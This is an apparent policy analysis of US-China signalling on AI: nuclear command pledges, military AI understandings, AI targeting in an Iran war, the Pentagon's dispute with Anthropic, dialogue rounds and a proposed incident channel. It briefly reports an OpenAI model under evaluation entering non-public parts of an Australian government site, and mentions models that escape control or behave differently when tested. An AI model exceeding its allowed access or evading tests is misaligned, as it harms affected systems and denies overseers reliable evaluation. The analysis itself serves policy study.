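The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons is narrower than what Western governments had already promised. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. It made a similar commitment with Britain and France. "Informing" covers the analysis of radar and satellite data used to warn a president that an attack is under way. The Lima wording would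 allow AI to detect an attack, recommend a response and choose the targets, as long as a president made the final decision, even with only a few minutes to say yes or no.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, shows how much of a nuclear launch a state can automate without removing humans altogether. Officers in a bunker could have launched rockets that ordered the remaining missiles to fire if Soviet leaders had switched the system on in a crisis, its sensors had detected nuclear explosions, and contact with the high command had been lost. Because the system still relied on those officers, Moscow could truthfully have endorsed the Lima sentence on human control.

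The Americans had wanted such a statement for at least a year. Press reports before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023 predicted an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* describes how the two sides failed to reach one. They did not even establish formal talks on the subject, and left it to Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and China's top diplomat, Wang Yi. Asia Financial's *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control Its Nuclear Arms* reported another American request in May 2024, when China had reportedly stopped taking part in arms control talks. In September China declined to support the Seoul blueprint on military AI, which contained a similar promise.

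Other governments also hesitated. The United States included a clause on human control of nuclear weapons in its February 2023 declaration on military AI but had removed it by November. A State Department official explained that the clause might have become a "stumbling block" for countries that would otherwise join.

### Why the nuclear pledge cost so little

Neither government was known to be planning to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of it (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Before Woodside, the former American official Joe Wang had called nuclear command "low-hanging fruit" and said that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" (Breaking Defense, *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China*, 2023). China's leaders have a further reason to agree, because the Communist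 Party insists on its own absolute command of the armed forces. Xi would be unlikely to let software make his most important military decision, whatever he thought of international limits.

The United States gave up nothing new either, since it had made the broader promise in 2022. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that the Biden administration had also addressed the subject in an October 2024 national security memorandum, whose accompanying rules barred agencies from taking humans out of the nuclear decision process.

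Outsiders could not verify whether either country kept its pledge. No system comparable to the test ban's seismic network can detect whether a country has removed a human from its chain of command. The relevant procedures and software are among each country's most closely guarded secrets.

The pledge also had little legal or political backing. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, note that it was not a formal agreement. China is not known to have changed any law to implement it. Biden had nine weeks left in office, and Sullivan answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would honor the understanding.

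### What China's change of position revealed

China took a year to make the pledge, so its leaders probably saw some drawback to it. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and has long argued that the larger power should cut its arsenal first, so it may have worried that even a harmless statement would draw it into negotiations. Lawfare also suggests "reactive devaluation", in which people value a proposal less because an adversary made it. Washington was already following the principle, which may have made the offer look worse because Beijing could not point to any American concession.

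The United States Institute of Peace notes that Lima was the first time China had made such a statement. Xi made it as head of state, and his foreign ministry published it at home and abroad. In the same readout, he lectured the Americans on matching words with actions, so a proven breach would embarrass him. But the audience cost would be small as long as outsiders could not prove a breach.

The short Lima statement committed the United States and China to less than two of their earlier agreements did. In 2014 Xi and President Barack Obama announced targets for greenhouse gas emissions, and in 2015 they promised not to support the theft of trade secrets through hacking. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* therefore overstates Lima when it claims that the statement went further than anything the two governments had agreed on other common problems over the previous decade and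 a half.

China's agreement in Lima suggests that it prefers to settle such matters with Washington as an equal, since it had declined a similar text in Seoul and later abstained at the UN. Xi's wish for a smooth transition to the Trump administration also helps explain the timing, since a last agreement with Biden was an easy way to create goodwill. Washington can infer little from either explanation about whether China would keep a limit that affected its plans.

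### Whether American law ties the president's hands

A month after Lima, Congress passed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2025, the annual defense policy law. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked one of the law's provisions to the Lima understanding and described the provision as requiring "positive human action" when a president's nuclear decision is carried out.

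Section 1638 of Congress's *FY2025 NDAA* declares it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle of requiring human action. The section prohibits nothing, sets no penalty and requires no reports from the Pentagon. It also supports the use of AI in early warning networks and military planning. It is somewhat more durable than the 2024 memorandum, because a president can withdraw a memorandum more easily than Congress can repeal a statute. But a president who ignored Section 1638 would face criticism rather than a clear legal obstacle.

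Congress considered a stronger rule in 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the version of the 2027 NDAA that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10 would ban using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Republican majority accepted this language from a bill by two senior Democrats. The draft would also write into law the Pentagon's existing requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Operators would need to be able to stop a weapon, and the military would have to keep records of how its systems selected targets. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to preserve human authority over lethal force.

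The ban was still a proposal in the autumn. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) reported in mid-October that the full House had passed its version of the NDAA, but the Senate's had passed only in committee. On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to include such rules.

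If enacted, the ban would constrain the United States more than anything said in Lima. An administration that wanted automated launch would have to change the law or break it, and officers and officials would have legal grounds to object. Congress drafted the ban for domestic reasons, which makes it more believable than a statement written to impress Beijing. But it would reveal more about Congress's intentions than the president's, and China could not verify whether the Pentagon was obeying it in classified systems.

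The same draft shows how much a willing legislature might leave out. It omits a ban on AI choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill. It urges the military to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous systems. It gives new duties to the Pentagon's independent testing office, although the administration has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

China has a harder time binding itself in this way. Xi heads both the Communist Party and the commission that commands the armed forces, and no Chinese court or legislature could enforce a military rule against him. A published rule might still influence the officers who had to follow it, but foreign governments would reasonably give it less weight than an American statute with the same wording. The absence of such a rule is also not strong evidence that China is unwilling to accept the restriction.

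### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding on military AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", or SI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries Reuters' report of the interview.

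Bessent described the understanding in three ways that differ widely in scope. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version could restrict existing weapons such as the Phalanx gun on American warships, which can fire at incoming missiles automatically. The last would restrict almost nothing, since neither government has proposed letting software start a war.

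The word "involved" is just as vague. It could mean that an officer examines every target, or that a general approves an operation in the morning and machines choose the targets for the rest of the day. As Treasury secretary, Bessent is also outside the military chain of command, so his wording may not match what the leaders discussed.

The official Chinese account does not settle the matter. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua, mentions AI only in a remark by Xi that the two countries should work together to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not mention weapons or an agreement about AI. Xinhua was willing to announce agreements from the meeting, since it reported one on an action plan for "strategic stability".

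Neither government appears to have published a joint text on military AI, if one exists. Udinmwen (2026) reported on November 28, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. A later Chinese statement repeating Bessent's description would make the understanding considerably more credible.

Mismatched readouts weaken a signal because they leave it unclear what either government promised. How much a broken promise hurts a leader politically depends on whether people know he made it. Chinese officers and citizens who read Xinhua would not know that Xi had promised anything about military operations, so they could hardly hold him to it. Washington would also struggle to accuse Beijing of breaking an agreement that Beijing never confirmed. The United States is just as free to back out, because its version exists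 mainly as remarks in a television interview.

The Trump administration has previously announced agreements that China did not confirm. After the leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, a US fact sheet listed agreements on the nuclear programs of Iran and North Korea that Chinese statements did not affirm, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, called the result of that summit "a mutually useful ambiguity", in which each government could advertise the version it preferred. After the September summit, the White House said the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's English account of Shenzhen still used "artificial intelligence".

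But China's silence does not prove that Bessent was wrong. The first Chinese readout from Lima also omitted the sentence on military AI, but the foreign ministry confirmed it the same day. Beijing may also have been reluctant to celebrate cooperation on AI in a week when Washington tightened its chip restrictions.

Some invented figures show how an observer might weigh the two accounts together. Suppose the observer starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that the leaders agreed on military AI, and that an American official would announce an agreement 90% of the time if there was one and 40% of the time if the leaders had only discussed the subject. Bessent's announcement then raises the probability of an agreement from 50% to 69%. If the first Chinese account would omit a real agreement 50% of the time, and would mention no agreement 95% of the time when there was none, the omission lowers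 the probability to 54%, close to where it started. The observer would still have to judge whether either government would do what it had agreed.

### AI targeting in the Iran war

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, the American military used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute that strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

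Maven reportedly used Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that a human makes the final decision. Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. One officer approving them all could have done little more than click, while 50 teams sharing the work around the clock would each have had about 72 minutes per target. The rate of strikes cannot show how carefully people reviewed the targets. Even a long review may add little if officers trust the machine too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

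The campaign took place before the Shenzhen meeting, but it would probably have complied with the pledge anyway. Humans decided to go to war and apparently approved the strikes, which satisfies at least the two narrower versions of Bessent's description. The most intensive known American use of AI in targeting would thus have needed no changes, which suggests that the pledge, read narrowly, constrains Washington very little.

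The war also shows that speed is valuable to the American military. A rule that forced officers to examine each target for a fixed time would slow it down. Even an administration that sincerely wanted human control might therefore resist such a rule, so accepting one would be a stronger signal of commitment.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic asked the US government for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*,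 2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reported in mid-November that the appeals ruling still stood.

The government's refusal is more informative than a speech because the Pentagon risked losing access to one of the strongest AI models, and spent months in court, rather than accept a written restriction on autonomous weapons. A government that expected never to want such weapons would have had less reason to do this. Pentagon policy already permits autonomous weapons after senior officials have reviewed them, so the military had an option to protect.

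The administration had another motive, though. Pentagon officials said they did not want weapons operating without human involvement, and that a private supplier should not decide which lawful uses the military could make of its product. A government could hold that view and still accept the same restriction in an agreement with China, where it would get something in return. The dispute shows that this administration resists restrictions from its contractors, but it is weaker evidence of how the administration would respond to restrictions that bound a rival equally.

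The court ruling may matter more for future agreements than the dispute itself. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. An AI system that refused forbidden orders would be a form of foreclosure guarantee, since the military could not choose to have it carry them out. A government that sees a supplier's influence over a model as dangerous is unlikely to welcome a model designed to disobey government orders, even if that would reassure Beijing.

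### Chinese military writing and purchases

There is less comparable evidence about China. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and its companies do not sue the military over contract terms. An observer who counted troubling incidents would find more in the United States, partly because American courts and newspapers expose them.

The writings of China's leaders and officers suggest that they want more autonomy in weapons. In his report to the 2022 Communist Party congress, Xi called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) describes Chinese military thinkers who expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow, which might force people out of many tactical decisions. But Sam Bresnick found in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) that many Chinese experts doubted whether AI systems would be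 reliable enough to trust in war.

Purchasing records are usually better evidence than essays, because purchases cost the military money. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, examined 343 Chinese military contracts related to AI and found that intelligent and autonomous vehicles were a major area of spending. Reuters' *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025) reported on Chinese tenders and patents for robot dogs that scout in packs and drones that recognize and track targets with little human help. Chinese defense officials have meanwhile promised to keep humans in control of weapons.

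These purchases are consistent with that promise, because a drone that can find a target without help may still need an officer's permission to fire. Tenders rarely specify whether it must. The United States buys similar systems. The contracts show that both militaries are acquiring the ability to act without a human, so their restraint would increasingly depend on orders and software settings that a commander could change in minutes. Public tenders reveal even less about nuclear command, since neither country would normally buy equipment for it openly.

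### What would make these pledges costly

Both governments could start by publishing the same statement about Shenzhen, defining "major" and "involved". That would still be cheap talk, but it would give other countries and domestic critics something definite to hold the leaders to.

For conventional weapons, the most promising costly signals are limits on speed. Each military could accept a minimum time for reviewing a target, or a maximum number of targets that one officer may approve in a day. A government that intended to rely on machine judgment would lose more from these rules than one that already expected officers to study each strike. Each side would then need evidence that the other's officers were following the rules. Records of target selection, like those the Senate draft would require, could provide some evidence if each side let the other examine samples from an exercise. Sharing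 real wartime records would be more convincing, but it could expose spies and satellites, and either government could alter the records first.

On nuclear weapons, the two governments would need to give up different things. China could adopt the broader Western commitment, which covers the information that reaches a leader as well as the leader's decision. This would constrain Beijing just as its military is developing the warning systems it would need to launch before incoming missiles land. Repeating the commitment would require nothing new of Washington. It could take a comparable step by enacting the Senate's ban and extending it to the choice of nuclear targets.

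Physical controls would be harder to reverse than either promise. If a missile could not launch until two people turned separate keys, with no electronic bypass, humans would stay in control even if a later leader changed his mind. Inspectors could look at the keys, but they would have to study the rest of the command system to be sure that the missile could not launch without them. Neither military could easily allow that, because the same knowledge could help an enemy block a legitimate order.

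## Government talks on AI from Geneva to Shenzhen

The leaders had only a few hours together at each summit, so their officials had to work out anything more detailed than a principle. American and Chinese officials have held two announced rounds of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. A third was due in November 2026.

### One round in Geneva

Biden and Xi approved the Geneva talks at Woodside in 2023, and the delegations met on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator.

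Both governments aired complaints afterwards. The Americans had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry and argued that the UN should be the main forum for governing AI.

The two governments also disagreed about which dangers were real. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) draws on four attendees, who recalled that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes and that the Chinese dismissed its worries about runaway AI (systems that escape human control) as academic. A government that only wanted to look cooperative would probably have agreed politely, since it would have given up nothing by agreeing. The dismissal suggests that Beijing either did not take the danger seriously in 2024 or suspected Washington of exaggerating it to hold China back. Neither attitude shows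 how China would respond to limits meant to address a danger it believed in.

The two governments discussed a second round in August 2024, but Biden left office without one. The US election was less than six months away when the delegations met in Geneva, so Beijing had good reason to wait for the next president. MacCarthy and Schonander partly blame the delegations, and recommend that senior officials bring genuine technical experts next time. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, called the results modest.

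Trump and Xi revived the idea of government talks on AI in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson then announced that they had agreed to hold them, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Some Chinese experts had wanted this for months. At the World Economic Forum in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had called for official talks to resume, the newsletter aisafetychina reported. Asia Times (2026) described suspicion among Chinese state media and commentators, who thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand.

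### AI joins the trade talks

The next round took place within a trade negotiation. Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng on September 20, 2026, at JPMorgan Chase's Manhattan headquarters. A trade truce due to expire on November 10 topped their agenda, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry calling the talks the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism.

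According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent said afterwards that the two sides had agreed on an emergency line and would meet again in Shenzhen. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) listed AI agents that escape control among the main risks on which the two sides hoped to agree.

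Chinese officials were therefore willing to discuss the danger they had reportedly dismissed in Geneva. They may have changed their minds because AI systems had become far more capable. But discussing a danger is cheap talk, and even a government unwilling to cooperate would want to hear what its rival feared.

Moving AI into the trade talks made a bargain easier to strike, because Bessent and He could offer each other tariff cuts and purchases, which the diplomats in Geneva could not. It also makes cooperation on AI harder to interpret. Either government might be agreeable about AI to protect the truce, and might stop if the trade talks went badly.

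### Two texts from Washington

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on September 25. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) came out late that night, and the Chinese government published its own summary the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the passages on AI from both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
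| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two texts match closely. Both call the November meeting the "next" exchange, so both governments seem to have counted the New York talks as the first. Each government has confirmed the dialogue and the incident channel in writing, so neither can now deny having agreed to them. That makes these promises firmer than the understanding on military AI that Bessent announced after Shenzhen.

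The difference in names could still give a government an excuse not to report an accident. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, so if an ordinary model caused the accident, the government could argue that the channel was meant for more advanced systems.

Trump and Xi sounded further apart than their texts did. Trump posted during the visit that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took to mean that he still opposed new guardrails. Xi told him that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported.

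Xi's remark deserves little weight, because he named no system that China would give up and no inspection it would accept. It also suited a government that wanted to look responsible beside Trump. Trump's post is somewhat more informative, because it made him look less cooperative while he was hosting Xi. It suggests that his administration is less likely to accept a general limit on AI. But the post also helped him at home, since many of his business supporters oppose regulation, and he approved the incident channel the same week.

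### The exchange due in November

Bessent explained what he wanted from the next round in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share what they had learned about testing powerful models before release and keeping people in charge of them, and to set up the direct channel for warnings. The purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He added that Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China.

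China did not publicly endorse that agenda. At the same dinner, its ambassador, Xie Feng, called for cooperation and for managing differences carefully, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's summary of the September agreement did not mention testing before release or human authority over decisions.

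Sharing testing methods would be useful to both countries. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggested two topics at a Brookings event in October: how to measure the risk of losing control of a model, and how to test a model that behaves differently once it recognizes a test. Either government could want the answers whether or not it would accept a limit, so this exchange could make AI safer while revealing little about intentions. A government would reveal more by sharing the results of tests that its own models had failed.

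It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and he and Trump discussed AI with the Chinese there. But neither Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting on November 19 nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview the next day mentions a separate session on AI. On November 24 Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the exchange had happened or named anyone who attended.

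The officials may have met quietly, or both governments may have decided to count the conversations in Shenzhen as the meeting. If they missed the date, an observer could learn little from the delay without knowing who asked for it. Holding the meeting would also have been a small step, though keeping even an easy promise on time gives a rival slightly more reason to rely on the next one.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They are likely to spend much of that meeting on tariff cuts and the trade truce, which they extended by two months in September. Neither government has announced an agenda for AI. Stan reported that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress would probably come from talks between the two delegations rather than in the summit's declaration.

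### How an incident report would work

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government site for health insurance statistics. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI was training and evaluating the model internally at the time and reported no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. If the site had belonged to the Chinese health ministry, what would the incident channel have required?

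Neither government has published a definition of an incident, so someone would first have to decide whether the event counted as one. The American proposal in New York covered threats to national security, which might leave out a break-in that exposed only statistics. In an autumn commentary, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited people involved in the Chinese negotiations and expected the two sides to work out which model behavior amounts to a serious loss of control. Under that approach, a model that left its test environment might count even if it did no damage.

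In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. That was easier than agreeing on a similar rule for AI, because both countries knew what a detonation was and AI has no equally obvious threshold for notification. A low threshold could produce so many reports that officials stopped reading them.

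The company would probably know about the break-in before any government did. It would have to tell officials in Washington, and one of them would have to contact Beijing. The September texts put no duty on companies and do not name the offices that will send and receive warnings. It is also unclear whether anyone will answer at night, which matters because software can act in seconds.

Responsibility is harder to assign when someone other than a model's maker is running it. Bessent described warnings about incidents involving each country's own models. Many Chinese companies let anyone download their models, so criminals in a third country could modify one and use it to attack an American hospital. After Shenzhen, Bessent complained that attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. It remains unspecified whether Beijing would have to warn Washington about a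 model run by neither the Chinese government nor the company that made it.

By reporting the break-in, Washington would tell Beijing that the company had an unreleased model able to get into protected systems, that its safeguards had failed, and roughly how long it had taken to notice. Beijing could use this information to judge how far ahead the company was, embarrass it in public or look for the same weakness. Neither government gave up anything comparable by agreeing to set up the channel.

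Suppose, for illustration, that admitting an AI failure does a government 10 units of harm. If its rival discovered the incident and mistook it for an attack, the rival would respond with a cyberattack that did 100 units of harm. If the chance of this is 20%, the expected harm from silence is 20, so the government does better to report. If the chance is 5%, the expected harm is only 5, and the government does better to stay silent. The channel would therefore carry mostly news that the rival was likely to find out anyway. Governments would seldom report failures inside a laboratory, which would reveal the most about how well a country controls its AI.

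Governments have behaved this way with other technologies. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on April 26, 1986, the Soviet Union told its neighbors nothing until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. After hackers obtained secret tools from the US National Security Agency, the agency reportedly warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools exploited, but it is not known to have warned Beijing. In May 2017 other attackers used that tool in the WannaCry attack, which disabled computers in China and many other countries.

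A government that voluntarily reported a failure its rival could not have discovered would be sending a costly signal of openness. The report would be only indirect evidence that the government was willing to accept a binding limit, although a government that reported its own failures would be easier to hold to one.

Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe that the break-in was an accident. A government that had ordered an attack would also want to call it an accident, so an explanation given after Beijing found the intruder would prove little. A warning that arrived before Beijing noticed anything, with enough technical detail to block the model, would be much more convincing, because sending it would defeat a deliberate attack, while an honest government would lose only some secrecy. Requiring such detail in warnings would make the channel more useful than a mere promise to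 call would.

Neither government has explained what should happen after a warning. The country receiving it might ask for the system's records, demand that the sender shut the system down, or disconnect its own networks. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without a shared understanding of how to respond, one country could still misread a technical event as an attack.

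Yuyuan Tantian wanted the November talks to settle deadlines, what information to share, and what would happen if a country failed to report. A penalty for not reporting would turn the channel from cheap talk into a way of tying hands. The penalty would work only if the other side could find out about concealed incidents, and nothing in the September texts provides for that.

### Hotlines that nobody answered

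Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that commentators have likened the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. That link began as a teleprinter line in 1963 and carried messages between American and Soviet leaders during the 1967 Middle East war, but lines between Washington and Beijing have a poorer record.

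The two countries set up a direct line between their presidents in 1998. After the Belgrade embassy bombing in May 1999, President Bill Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin to apologize, but Jiang did not speak to him for about a week. After the midair collision near Hainan in April 2001, American officials spent hours calling Chinese counterparts who did not answer or call back. The defense ministries agreed to their own telephone link in 2008. Kurt Campbell, then Biden's chief adviser on Asia, complained in 2021 that the few times the Americans had used a hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

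China has also cut off contact in protest. It canceled several military dialogues in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon on February 4, 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused. The Chinese defense ministry blamed the United States for creating the wrong atmosphere. The United States also put off contact that week, when Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing over the balloon.

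Direct contact has sometimes worked. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to assure him that the United States was not about to attack, and Li took both calls. Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to restore military communication, and regional commanders from the two countries held a call in September 2024.

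The calls may have gone unanswered for reasons that have little to do with bad faith. Chinese officers may need the party leadership's approval before they can say anything, and the leadership may need time to learn what happened. Chinese officials have also argued that hotlines encourage the United States to operate close to China's coast by making accidents seem less dangerous. The unanswered calls may therefore be weak evidence of whether the Chinese government would accept limits on AI.

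The failures of 1999, 2001 and 2023 are an imperfect guide to an AI emergency, though. Each time, Washington was calling about something that had angered Beijing, which had reason to delay. If Washington called to warn that an American model had escaped and was heading for Chinese power stations, Beijing would want to hear the details at once. The record is more worrying when the call is a question, because an American official who asked whether an unidentified intruder was Chinese might wait a long time for an answer.

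ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that at the September summit the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises and improving communication during them. If they follow it, officers might find it easier to contact each other in the next emergency. The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, and neither government has explained how the two would work together if an AI incident looked like a military attack.

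### Whether talks reveal anything

A skeptic can reasonably argue that attending talks shows nothing about a government's intentions. A government that hopes for an agreement will attend, but so will one that doesn't want an agreement and comes to look responsible, learn what worries its rival and perhaps slow it down. Accepting the invitation requires almost nothing of a government, and either side can stop coming. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, doubts that the talks can lead to arms control at this stage. China Daily reports that he cited the two countries' different views of the risks and the lack of data on which to base a negotiation.

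Others think talks matter because of what they make possible. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the same event that official talks show Chinese officials that their leaders approve of working on the subject. He suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and adding more over time. Talks also let each side ask what evidence would convince the other, which it must know to design a persuasive signal.

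The agenda matters more here than the number of meetings. MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to stay modest and technical, and to exclude export controls, open models and access to American models. This would protect the talks from the quarrels that soured Geneva, but it would also rule out many of the concessions that would require a real sacrifice from either government. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby would bring back one of the excluded topics by having Washington consider looser chip controls in return for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Such a trade would be far more informative than an exchange of testing methods, and much harder to agree on.

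The evidence so far favors the skeptics. The Geneva talks led to no second round, and the New York talks helped produce a channel that still has no public rules. But talks can seem unproductive for years before they lead to anything. American and Soviet negotiators began discussing intermediate-range missiles in 1981, and the Soviet delegation walked out in 1983. Four years later, after both governments had changed what they were prepared to offer, they signed a treaty that opened Soviet bases to American inspectors.

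## China's proposals for global AI governance

American and Chinese officials have rarely met to discuss AI, but China has steadily made proposals to other countries. Since 2023 it has published a set of principles and a 13-point plan for governing AI, and founded an international organization in Shanghai.

These proposals are useful evidence because Chinese officials wrote them. At the summits and in the UN votes on weapons, China mostly had to accept or reject other governments' wording, and could blame that wording when it declined. In its own proposals, it could have included any limit it was willing to accept.

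### The Initiative and the Action Plan

Xi Jinping introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative on October 18, 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure program. The text, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), warns of "unpredictable risks" and puts equal emphasis on development and security. It also complains about Washington's conduct. It opposes "exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" (IAPP, *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023) and condemns "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. The day before Xi spoke, the United States had tightened its controls on sales of AI chips to China.

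Global Times reported that China proposed a safety-testing system based on levels of risk. The Initiative also states that AI must always stay under human control and that major countries should be "prudent and responsible" with military AI. Biden and Xi used much the same words about military AI in Lima a year later, so that part of the Lima statement required nothing new of Beijing.

China released its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) on July 26, 2025, at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. The table sorts the plan's 13 points by main purpose.

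| Point | Main request | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faster building of digital infrastructure and wider use of AI | Access |
| 2 | Joint research and fewer "technology barriers" | Access |
| 3 | AI in manufacturing, health care, farming and other fields | Access |
| 4 | Power, networks and data centers, with support for developing countries | Aid and access |
| 5 | Open-source software and shared technical documents | Access |
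| 6 | Better data, with freer movement across borders | Access |
| 7 | Standards for energy and water efficiency | Standards |
| 8 | Technical standards through international bodies | Standards |
| 9 | Use of reliable AI in public services, with regular safety assessments | Access and safety |
| 10 | Risk assessment, testing, traceability and emergency response | Safety |
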